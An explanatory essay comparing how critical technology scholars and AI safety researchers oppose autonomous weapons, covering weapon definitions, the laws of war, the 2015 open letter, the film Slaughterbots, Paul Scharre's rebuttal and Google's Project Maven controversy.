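# Autonomous weapons: why critical technology scholars and AI safety researchers disagree

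## Autonomous weapons and the two groups that oppose them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, while armies have continued to build them. Two groups of researchers have been prominent opponents. Critical scholars study military AI as a product of institutions, money and power. They see autonomous weapons as the latest product of militarism, which is the belief that military force is the natural route to security, together with the institutions built on that belief. Safety researchers work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and they fear mass killing, arms races and machines that people can no longer correct. Members of both groups have asked for many of the same rules, but their reasons are hard to reconcile.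 Some of the difficulty comes from vocabulary, starting with the word "autonomous".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US military's revised rules, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), define an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means use force on. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same wording in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and explains how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of armoured vehicle. The person does not know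 which object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. This process does not require AI, and the ICRC counts landmines, which work the same way, as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

Israel's Harpy is a clear case. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that waits over an area until it finds a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, reportedly uses AI to find, choose and attack targets where jamming has cut the radio link. The most famous case is also the least certain. The Signal's *Terminators* describes the Turkish Kargu-2 drones that Libyan government forces launched in March 2020 as the first known "killer robots" to hunt people, but Just Security notes that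 the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. A UN report found that the drones could attack without a data link to their operator. That does not show that they chose their own targets, because some drones keep flying towards a target that a person picked before the signal dropped.

Three other kinds of system are often called autonomous weapons. One is the remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which has a crew on the ground who choose the target and fire. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, class drones as remote-controlled robots that can perform some subtasks, such as surveillance, on their own. But they add that drones made it easy to imagine machines that kill without human control, which may be why the public readily confuses drones with autonomous weapons.

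Defensive systems are harder to separate, because many are autonomous weapons by any of these definitions. The Phalanx gun on US warships tracks incoming missiles by radar and, in automatic mode, fires at them by itself, because a crew would react too slowly. It differs from a feared "killer robot" in that it sits on a ship, shoots at missiles and has an operator who can stop it. Governments have long treated such weapons leniently. Before 2023, the Department of Defense let supervised autonomous systems defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they did not select humans as targets. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rules also exempt systems from senior review if they defend uncrewed vehicles and fire only at equipment.

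A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally approves each attack. One example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. The ICRC leaves such software out of its analysis of autonomous weapons, but the Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If an officer approves a list of names in seconds, there can be very little difference between software proposing targets and choosing them.

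The same hardware can also count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission under loose supervision, but its operators reportedly have to approve each attack. In practice, that makes it what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, because it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a person has selected. The idea of a group is vague, as an example in Just Security shows. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, whose *Rolling text* (2025) describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target", is firmer. According to a United Nations transcript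 of its last session in 2026, a weapon still counts as autonomous when people name only a class of targets and the system finds the particular objects.

### What the law asks of an attacker

Both groups appeal to three duties in the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and never to direct an attack at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

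A commander using an ordinary weapon makes these judgements about one target at a known time. The ICRC argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon has to make them at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out across its area and period of operation. This is manageable when the target is an enemy submarine, which remains a military object and sounds quite different from a merchant ship. It is much harder when the target is a utility truck, because soldiers and fleeing families drive the same models. It is hardest when the targets are people, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier gains legal protection within seconds. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects users cannot understand and predict, and to restrict the rest.

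Some roboticists have drawn the opposite conclusion. Bareis and Bächle cite Ronald Arkin's well-known position that autonomous weapons could fight more justly than soldiers. Better recognition software would weaken the ICRC's point about misread gestures, but not the rest of its argument, that the law places its duties on human beings and that the person who activates the weapon cannot know what it will hit.

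### Critical scholars

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, is the best known of the critical scholars in this debate. According to her AI Now Institute profile, she spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center before moving to Lancaster University in England. She has opposed military AI since the 1980s, when she and her colleagues at Xerox organised Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility to argue against automating the command of nuclear weapons, as she recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*. Jutta Weber is a philosopher of technology and media sociologist at Paderborn University in Germany, and Elke Schwarz is a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London. The AI Now Institute in New York, on whose advisory board Suchman has served, studies the power of technology companies.

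They trained in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make, promote and use technologies, and in neighbouring fields such as critical security studies and political economy, which examines how ownership, investment and state power shape what gets built. Universities and public research agencies pay for most of the work, and charitable foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have supported AI Now. They publish in journals such as *Social Studies of Science* and *Critical Studies on Security*, and in AI Now's policy reports.

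The 2021 interview illustrates the method. A US government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had just published a report of about 750 pages urging more spending on military AI. Suchman criticized the commission for assuming that security comes from military dominance and that dominance comes from AI. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, companies with an interest in what it recommended. The commission also described an arms race with China as a fact, whereas Suchman holds that talk of an arms race helps produce one by making investment seem necessary.

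She also made a more technical objection. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs because those categories are stable, but "combatant" and "civilian" are not stable categories, and more data will not make them stable. She said that military talk of "precision" conflates whether a weapon hits the chosen target with whether that target was the right one.

Much of this rests on the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which the STS scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009. Bareis and Bächle quote their definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that science and technology are supposed to bring about. Such a vision attracts money and support long before the technology works. Suchman's example is the commission's prediction that AI would shrink the time for military decisions from minutes to seconds.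 This could be a reason for states to agree to slow down, but the commission concluded that the United States needed more automation, which would help make the prediction come true.

The argument has limits, because a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and rival armies may really be racing. Bareis and Bächle also describe fully autonomous weapons beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility rather than a military reality, but reports about the V2U make that judgement harder to defend. Even with these limits, it is still worth asking, as Suchman does, who decided that acceleration was the only response and what it would take to de-escalate.

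### Safety researchers

The safety researchers come from other departments, usually computer science, physics or analytic philosophy. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Anthony Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology.

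Much of their funding comes from technology fortunes. Elon Musk paid for the institute's first research grants in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, later gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy, which spends the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped set up Russell's research centre at Berkeley. These researchers publish at machine-learning conferences and in popular books. They also often publish open letters, and the institute's 2015 letter against autonomous weapons is an early example.

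Russell's main argument is that autonomous weapons would let small groups kill on a mass scale. Every rifle needs a soldier to fire it, but a small group could launch as many cheap anti-personnel drones as it could buy if they needed no operators. Identifying targets more accurately would not reduce this danger and might increase it, since an attacker could select victims by age or ethnicity.

Safety researchers also worry about AI in general. They use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and "loss of control" to mean AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. They see a weapon that picks its own targets as one instance of a general problem, and an alarming one because its mistakes can kill people.

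Suchman is dismissive of this larger picture. In 2021 she told Hendrix that AI was "data analytics" under a marketing name, and that many people in the field doubted Nick Bostrom's idea of machines surpassing human abilities. Her description of the technology has aged badly, but her point about combatants and civilians does not depend on it, since a far more capable machine would still have to apply categories that people dispute. More fundamentally, Russell starts from the growing capability of AI and reasons to its dangers, whereas Suchman asks why people make claims about capability, and funding is usually part of her answer.

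### Three meanings of "control"

Almost everyone in the debate wants human control, and "control" can mean at least three things.

Human control can mean an operator's control of a weapon. Diplomats usually use the term in this sense, as did the ICRC when it called on states, in *Autonomous weapons* (November 2026), to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Even in this sense, the term is disputed. The expert group at the UN refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States asks for appropriate human judgement, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains requires neither manual control nor a human "in the loop" who approves each attack. A person need only weigh up the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

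Control can also mean humanity's control of AI, the sense that matters most to safety researchers, or the public's control of its armed forces, the sense critical scholars tend to use. Bareis and Bächle observe that agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, commonly give up transparency and public accountability for speed and secrecy. Improving the operator's screen would not make these agencies more transparent or accountable.

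A system can easily be under one of these kinds of control without being under the others. A landmine is out of its operator's control, but poses no threat to humanity's control of AI. A fleet of drones might perfectly obey commanders who answer to no parliament or court, and an engineer would call that fleet controlled, though a critical scholar would not. Conversely, an elected legislature could publicly approve an AI system that people later become unable to correct.

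The same phrase can therefore refer to quite different dangers. When the ICRC writes of a "loss of human control", it means that the person who activated a weapon cannot determine in advance whom or what it will strike. Safety researchers use nearly identical words for AI that people cannot correct. A fourth use appears in a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president, which the ICRC quotes in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). They urged states to act before the weapons "proliferated beyond control", which refers to their spread among armies and armed groups.

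The term "arms race" causes similar confusion. Safety researchers use it for a danger that rules might avert, and they consider warning of it a public service. Suchman saw the term in 2021 as a sales pitch, so the same warning could sound like advertising to her.

### A rough division

Many opponents of autonomous weapons, including humanitarian disarmament organisations, belong to neither group. The ICRC argues from the law and from what earlier weapons did to people, and its models are the treaties on landmines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty that both prohibits and regulates. Neither position depends on a theory of militarism or a forecast about superhuman AI.

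The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) overlaps with both groups. The roboticist Noel Sharkey founded it in 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and Suchman is a member. Its roboticists have technical training similar to that of the safety researchers, and they share the critical scholars' distrust of what armies and manufacturers promise.

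Members of each group also disagree among themselves. Suchman has argued against automating the identification of targets and points to the states that want a ban. Bareis and Bächle, who draw on her work as well as on Weber's and Schwarz's, are more wary of the campaign's vocabulary. They regard "meaningful human control" as a constructed term that helps to shape what it seems to describe, and they note that people rarely demand the same oversight of landmines. Individuals also shift. By 2025 The Signal was reporting Suchman's view that militaries had entered "a new arms race", an expression she had critiqued four years earlier. Safety researchers have disagreed on a more basic question, with some doubting that autonomous weapons are an existential concern at all.

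## The 2015 open letter and the film Slaughterbots

The campaign against autonomous weapons began several years before AI researchers joined it in large numbers. ICRAC's four founders met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them remotely, after reading each other's papers. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recalled in *Armed military robots* (2013) that autonomous weapons had appeared in the plans of every US armed service since the early 2000s. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called for talks on arms control for military robots. They worried that armed robots might make wars easier to start, and they held that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

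In 2013 ICRAC and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which demanded an international ban on autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. In Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Sharkey described the weapons as "computer-directed weapons systems" rather than the "self-willed" robots of film, and predicted that they would cope badly with an enemy who adapts.

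Governments held their first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum that can restrict particular types of weapon. Sharkey announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014) that the committee had achieved the first part of its mission, which was to start a discussion. The CCW decides by consensus, however, so a single government can stop a discussion from becoming a negotiation.

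### The letter of July 2015

The open letter was Russell's idea, GBH (2015) reported, and the Future of Life Institute organised it. Russell wanted the people who might one day build these weapons to speak up. He and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the next day, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted 14 current or past presidents of the field's professional bodies among them. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. Walsh hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along", Communications of the ACM (2015) reported.

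The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which is only a few paragraphs long, begins by predicting that armies would be able to deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. That prediction has held up fairly well, if the reports about Russia's V2U drone are right.

They then set aside most of the existing debate. They acknowledged that robots might spare the lives of the owner's soldiers and might also make governments readier to fight, which had been one of ICRAC's main worries. But they wrote that the "key question" was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They said a race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. This is plausible, because armies seldom leave a rival's advantage unanswered, but it is a strong claim and they gave no argument for it.

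The signatories then argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not require expensive materials that are hard to obtain, so every significant military power could mass-produce them and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Because the weapons would be cheap, the signatories expected them to reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. They thought such weapons would be ideal for assassinations, for subduing a population and for killing the members of one ethnic group. All of these harms could occur even if the weapons worked as intended. Cheap and ordinary parts also make the weapons hard to ban, which is a problem for the signatories' own remedy.

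Lastly, the signatories argued that most AI researchers had no more interest in building weapons than most chemists or biologists, and did not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. They ended the letter by calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This wording is narrower than the Campaign's slogans. The signatories explicitly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and the word "offensive" seems to exclude missile defences.

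Teresa Heffernan, a literature scholar, objects to the picture of AI as a peaceful field that others might tarnish. In her chapter of Bareis and Bächle's edited volume, she argues that the researchers' open letter "sidesteps" the AI industry's long involvement in war, since American military money built up Silicon Valley during the Cold War and again in the 1980s. This history weakens the comparison with chemists, though less than it might seem to, because chemists had also built weapons before they supported a treaty against them. It does not affect the forecast about cheap weapons.

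The letter greatly enlarged the movement, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed it for that reason. An early tally by the Future of Life Institute (2015) listed 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people, and the total later passed 34,000. In 2017, 137 chief executives of AI companies asked the UN for a ban. In 2018, 240 organisations and nearly 3,100 individuals went further than asking governments to act and pledged to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Conn (2018) gave these figures for the institute in *The Risks Posed By Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Conn also argued, as the 2015 letter had not, that countries and AI laboratories in an arms race would feel pressure to take shortcuts on safety. Safety researchers have the same worry about advanced AI in general, and they later cited it as one link between these weapons and existential risk.

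### Suchman's reasons for signing

Suchman signed the letter and explained her decision seven weeks after the announcement, in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (Suchman, 2015). She was less impressed by the celebrities than by the number of computer scientists, who are "not a group prone to political calls to action". She agreed with them that the developments were specific and imminent, and that the problem was the steady automation of existing weapons, not a humanoid or "sentient" robot.

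Her own reasons start with the word "decision". People who speak of delegating the decision to kill to a machine, she argued, overlook that a decision normally involves deliberation, which a machine does not do. Someone has to specify in advance, in a form a computer can process, what makes a person a legitimate target. Suchman thought nobody could define targets clearly enough to automate their identification reliably, except for non-human targets with very specific signatures, such as incoming missiles. She also asked who would bear the moral and legal responsibility on which the laws of war depend. She called those laws "partial and fragile" in their reach but still the best current hope of setting limits on killing.

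The letter's signatories did not discuss target identification or responsibility, and Suchman did not discuss terrorists, black markets or the reputation of AI. Her counterpart to the arms race was "irreversibility", an idea from the sociology of technology. As governments put money and political capital into a project, and organisations and equipment grow up around it, the project becomes harder to undo. This argument, like the letter's, implies that governments should act early, but it does not depend on rivalry between states, because a single country with a large enough budget could lock itself in.

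Suchman doubts that weapons can target reliably, while the signatories were confident that the weapons were nearly feasible. The two positions are compatible because they set different standards. A lawful weapon has to distinguish fighters from civilians nearly every time, which a weapon for terrorising a city need not do. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a weapon of the kind he feared would need to be only 90 percent reliable, and that "even 50 percent would be fine". Better recognition software would therefore answer part of Suchman's objection but would not address Russell's.

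The groups were already working together in 2015. Heather Roff, a political scientist, had helped draft the letter. She told the BBC that drones differed from the weapons in question because a human being made the decision and could answer for it. Suchman reported this with a reservation about the criteria the US military used to choose drone targets. Roff was also starting a study of "meaningful human control", funded by the Future of Life Institute, with Article 36, the disarmament group that had formulated the term.

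### The film and its arithmetic

By 2017 Russell thought the message was not getting through. He told Crowder about a meeting at which a very senior US defence official had assured him, "with a straight face", that autonomous weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never been worried about that. He wrote a one-page outline for a short video, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the project. Russell presented the video, *Slaughterbots*, in Geneva in November 2017, at an event the Campaign hosted during the UN talks, according to its entry on shortfil.ms. It drew more than two million views within weeks.

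The film lasts just under eight minutes. It opens with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, showing off a new product on stage. Longreads describes it as a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries three grams of explosive. The drone flies at a mannequin and blows a hole in its forehead. Later, swarms of these drones kill members of parliament and then hundreds of politically active students, whom the attackers apparently picked out through their social media profiles. The drones are computer-generated. Russell appears at the end to say that the film shows the result of combining technologies that already exist, and that there is still time to prevent it.

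Russell said that the idea for the sales pitch came entirely from the production company. The pitch looks like a critical scholar's contribution because it shows a firm profiting from selling mass murder as precision, whereas Russell's own argument does not depend on who profits.

Russell argues that one person can launch ten thousand drones if they need no pilots. He compared this with Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one. "Once you turn over the ability to kill to the machine," he said, "you can have as much death as you want." On this view, small drones become weapons of mass destruction because a small group can use as many as it can afford, even though a single drone, unlike a nuclear bomb, is not one. The idea predates the film and appeared in the headline of a 2015 Scientific American article,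 *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

The drones in the film are very cheap. The chief executive says that a $25 million order buys enough of them "to kill half a city", and adds that it will be "the bad half". He does not name the city, but if it has a million inhabitants, the order would kill 500,000 people at $50 each, assuming that every drone works and finds a different victim. At the 50 percent reliability that Russell thought sufficient, each death would take two drones on average, so each drone would have to cost $25.

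A figure that Russell and his colleagues gave in 2018 allows a rough check of the salesman's claim. They estimated that the $2 billion budget of the armed group ISIS could "probably" buy millions of such weapons, which implies a price of at most about $1,000 each. At that price, $25 million would buy 25,000 drones, which at 50 percent reliability would kill about 12,500 people. That is half of a small town, and one-fortieth of the deaths in the example of a city of a million. The salesman would then be exaggerating a great deal, but 12,500 deaths from one purchase would still be mass killing.

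A charge that goes off against a forehead can be small, so the amount of explosive needed is hardly a constraint. At three grams each, 25,000 drones would carry 75 kilograms in total. Transport matters more for the largest numbers of drones. War on the Rocks quotes Tegmark describing a million killer drones leaving "the back of a single truck". A truck with a 20-tonne load could carry that many only if each drone weighed 20 grams or less, including its motors, battery and camera. However, a few tens of thousands would be enough for the mass-killing argument.

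### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre wrote the best-known rebuttal, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the Pentagon working group behind the American policy on autonomous weapons and was then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the article's opening, which CNAS also posted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he judged that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that people could build such a drone but disputed four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large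 coordinated attacks.

Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces long extracts.

Scharre pointed out that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and that something "as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. Russell and his co-authors replied that the British had every reason to find a defence against German bombers during the Blitz, but after nine months and 40,000 sorties against major cities, their countermeasures were no more than 1.5 percent effective.

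The war in Ukraine has since provided a better test of drone defenses than chicken wire or the Blitz. According to BGR's *Fishing Nets Are Becoming A Powerful Counter To War Drones*, Ukraine has hung fishing nets over hundreds of miles of road, and over bridges and hospitals. In the frontline city of Kherson, they have become essential for keeping supply routes open. Scharre was right that a cheap barrier can stop drones. But civilian casualties from short-range drones still rose by 120 percent in 2025, by the UN's count. Nets protect only the places they cover, and people have to leave those places. Jamming, another defense on Scharre's list, cuts the link between drone and pilot, but a drone that needs no pilot can keep flying without that link.

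Scharre found it fanciful that states would mass-produce such weapons for mass killing. But Russell and his co-authors cited the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres that was already in mass production, though it still needed a radio link. They also cited a 2016 test in which three US fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a swarm. The drones were unarmed, but Russell and his co-authors could not see why reconnaissance alone would need so many in close formation. They expected production to "ramp up dramatically" once a single operator could launch thousands.

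Drone production rose before autonomy became common. Ukraine aimed to make 4.5 million drones in 2025 and Russia reportedly planned 3 to 4 million, according to European Security & Defence, yet an operator still steered the most common type at the front through a video feed. Both sides of the exchange can find some support in this. Governments have mass-produced small lethal drones on a scale that few people imagined in 2017, but they have used them to fight each other's armies, and mostly without the autonomy that Russell regards as decisive. His argument therefore remains untested. If the missing part is software, however, the step from millions of piloted drones to a very large autonomous arsenal may be shorter than it looked before the drones existed.

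Scharre and Russell's disagreement about terrorists was partly about what a treaty could do. Scharre argued that nothing could keep the basic technology from terrorists, because anyone could turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon. Russell answered, in his interview with Crowder, that a treaty does not have to stop small numbers, because somebody who wants a few dozen drones "may as well" pilot them. Autonomy becomes necessary only for attacks with tens of thousands of drones, which have to be made in factories. He pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but nobody mass-produces the weapons, partly because chemical companies must check their customers' identities and report large orders.

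This is a good answer to the objection that a ban would disarm only those who comply, though it was better in 2017 than it is today. A chemical company can notice an order for 500 tons of a precursor, but drone factories now make millions of airframes for legal purposes, and an inspector could not tell from counting them what software they will run.

In his last contribution to the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) described an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and another by three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy and eventually swarms, but still thought it unlikely that the groups behind such attacks would ever cause mass destruction. The Syrian attack gives Russell's argument little support, since 13 drones are well within the range where he saw no need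 for autonomy.

Scharre also wrote, in a piece that CNAS (2018) excerpted, that he and his critics agreed on what was technically feasible. He thought differing views of society, politics and institutions explained their dispute at least as much as science and engineering did. Critical scholars study these social, political and institutional questions, but the people arguing about them in *IEEE Spectrum* were a former Pentagon official on one side and, on the other, a computer scientist, two physicists and a colleague from their institute.

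Scharre did accept the worry about dictators, calling it "very valid" in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). He observed that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, as happened when the Eastern Bloc collapsed, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check. This is the part of the 2015 letter that requires neither failed export controls nor competent terrorists, because the buyer is a government. He did not come to support a complete ban, which he still considered unrealistic in late 2025, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

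### An argument without runaway AI

Russell and his co-authors also returned to the official who had talked about Skynet, writing that the chance of such an event was "completely unconnected to the risk of humans using autonomous weapons as WMDs". Although Russell leads a research centre devoted to keeping advanced AI under human control, he did not present killer drones as a first case of machines escaping it. *Slaughterbots* is frightening because every drone in it does exactly what its owner wants.

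People who think superintelligence is a fantasy, or who distrust the companies that warn about it, can therefore accept the whole argument. It also leads to a rule that Suchman could support for her own reasons, which is that a person must judge each attack. Under that rule, someone deliberates before each killing, as she wanted, and the number of killings cannot grow faster than the number of people willing to approve them. Russell told Crowder that a treaty might cover only anti-personnel weapons and permit autonomy in submarine warfare or air combat, where mass killing of this kind is not a danger. He thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not.

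The alliance continued after the first film. When it released a sequel, the Future of Life Institute (2021) endorsed the ICRC's call for a treaty and announced a panel with Russell, Tegmark, and speakers from the ICRC and the Campaign.

A critical scholar is more likely to be troubled by the military uses of AI that Russell accepted. He stressed that he did not want to ban AI from the armed forces, and said it could help with surveillance, intelligence analysis, tactics and strategy. In these activities, software sorts people into categories before anyone launches a weapon, and Suchman had objected to the sorting as well as to the launch.

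### Weber and the word "autonomous"

In her 2021 chapter *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary*, Weber describes *Slaughterbots* as possibly one of the most influential pictures of drones to date. She focuses on the data that drones collect and use, and questions the idea that a drone can be an autonomous machine "without human influence". In ethics and everyday speech, an autonomous being sets its own aims. In robotics the word means much less, and even a torpedo that steers towards a sound counts as autonomous. The drones in the film seem to act on their own will, but they follow criteria that somebody has programmed. One person decided that students with certain political views should die, somebody else had gathered the students' profiles, and the drones matched faces to a list.

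Russell slightly encourages the confusion at the end of the film, when he warns against "allowing machines to choose to kill humans". This suggests that the machine makes the choice, but in both Weber's account and the film's plot, people have already made it.

This makes little difference to the argument about mass killing. Russell's argument depends on drones that can attack without a pilot for each one, and a programmed drone can do that as well as a wilful one. Poor data would not save many lives either, because a swarm with the wrong profiles would kill other students instead. Weber herself thinks that swarms of this kind could become weapons of mass destruction. She supports a ban and welcomes the film as a more realistic picture of AI than Hollywood's evil superintelligence. On these points she is much closer to Russell than to Scharre.

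Her criticism is stronger against the remedy. If human influence enters through databases and target criteria long before launch, a treaty that regulates only what happens after launch will miss much of that influence. A government could give up autonomous drones, keep the profiles and the software that ranks them, and send piloted aircraft instead. It would kill more slowly because it would need pilots, but it would use the same list. In a later article, *A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence*, Weber complained that the focus on autonomous weapons and "meaningful human control" had long meant that military data science received little attention.

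## Project Maven and military funding of AI research

Military data science became controversial once, in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Maven labelled objects in the footage so that analysts could find them faster. People still chose the targets and fired, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The protesters objected to helping with the work that comes before an attack, which the signatories of the 2015 letter had not opposed.

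### Google's contract and the staff revolt

Robert Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording more video than analysts could handle, and Work wanted software to turn it into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed", as quoted in Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*. Workers labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories of object, to train an algorithm to detect and classify similar objects in new footage. The Pentagon disclosed the number of categories but not what they were.

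Google began work on Project Maven in late 2017 through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia. The public learned of Google's involvement only in March 2018, when journalists reported an argument on an internal mailing list. Other companies were also interested, and more than 100 had attended a Maven industry event in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Google's spokespeople said that the software was for "non-offensive uses only", but it looked for objects including vehicles, buildings and people, and the Air Force used the results in its targeting.

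Eric Schmidt sat on the board of Google's parent company and chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. At a conference in November 2017, he praised Maven without mentioning Google's contract. He said people in the industry were reluctant because they worried about the military "using their stuff to kill people incorrectly".

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel Project Maven. They also wanted a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology", as quoted in The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018). A few resigned in May. On 1 June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, and six days later it published a set of AI principles.

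In these principles, Google promised not to supply AI for weapons. It also said it would keep working with the military, as the sociologist Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*. This was less than the employees had asked for. Software that finds people in drone footage easily counts as "warfare technology", but whether it is a weapon is debatable. *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, observed at the time that AI had made the definition of a weapon less clear. Google could arguably have taken another contract much like Maven without breaking its promise.

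Google dropped the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement. He and his co-author argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. By July, Google was one of four AI companies with Pentagon contracts for foundation models.

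Google's employees did not stop Project Maven, but they changed who built the software and, for some years, what Google would sell. After Google left, Anduril and Palantir took over the work, and American forces later used Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, to help find targets in Iran.

### The academics' letter

In May 2018, ICRAC published an open letter supporting the Google staff, written by Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google employee. Just over 90 academics signed it at first, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and it had 1,179 signatures by 25 June.

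ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* argued that Maven would involve Google in targeted killing. Its signatories were especially worried about "signature strikes", in which American forces attack people because their behaviour, as seen from a drone, suggests that they are militants. Analysts had classed all adult men in some areas as militants. The signatories wrote that better image analysis could not solve such problems, which required accountability to international institutions and a deeper understanding of events on the ground.

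The signatories also thought that Maven would lead to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly planned to put the software on the drones themselves, including armed ones, and commanders who came to trust it would be tempted to drop human review. Someone who cared only about autonomous weapons could sign for this reason. But the signatories also objected to Google itself, because it held personal data on people all over the world and might one day combine them with one country's military surveillance records. The 2015 letter hardly mentioned companies and did not raise this objection.

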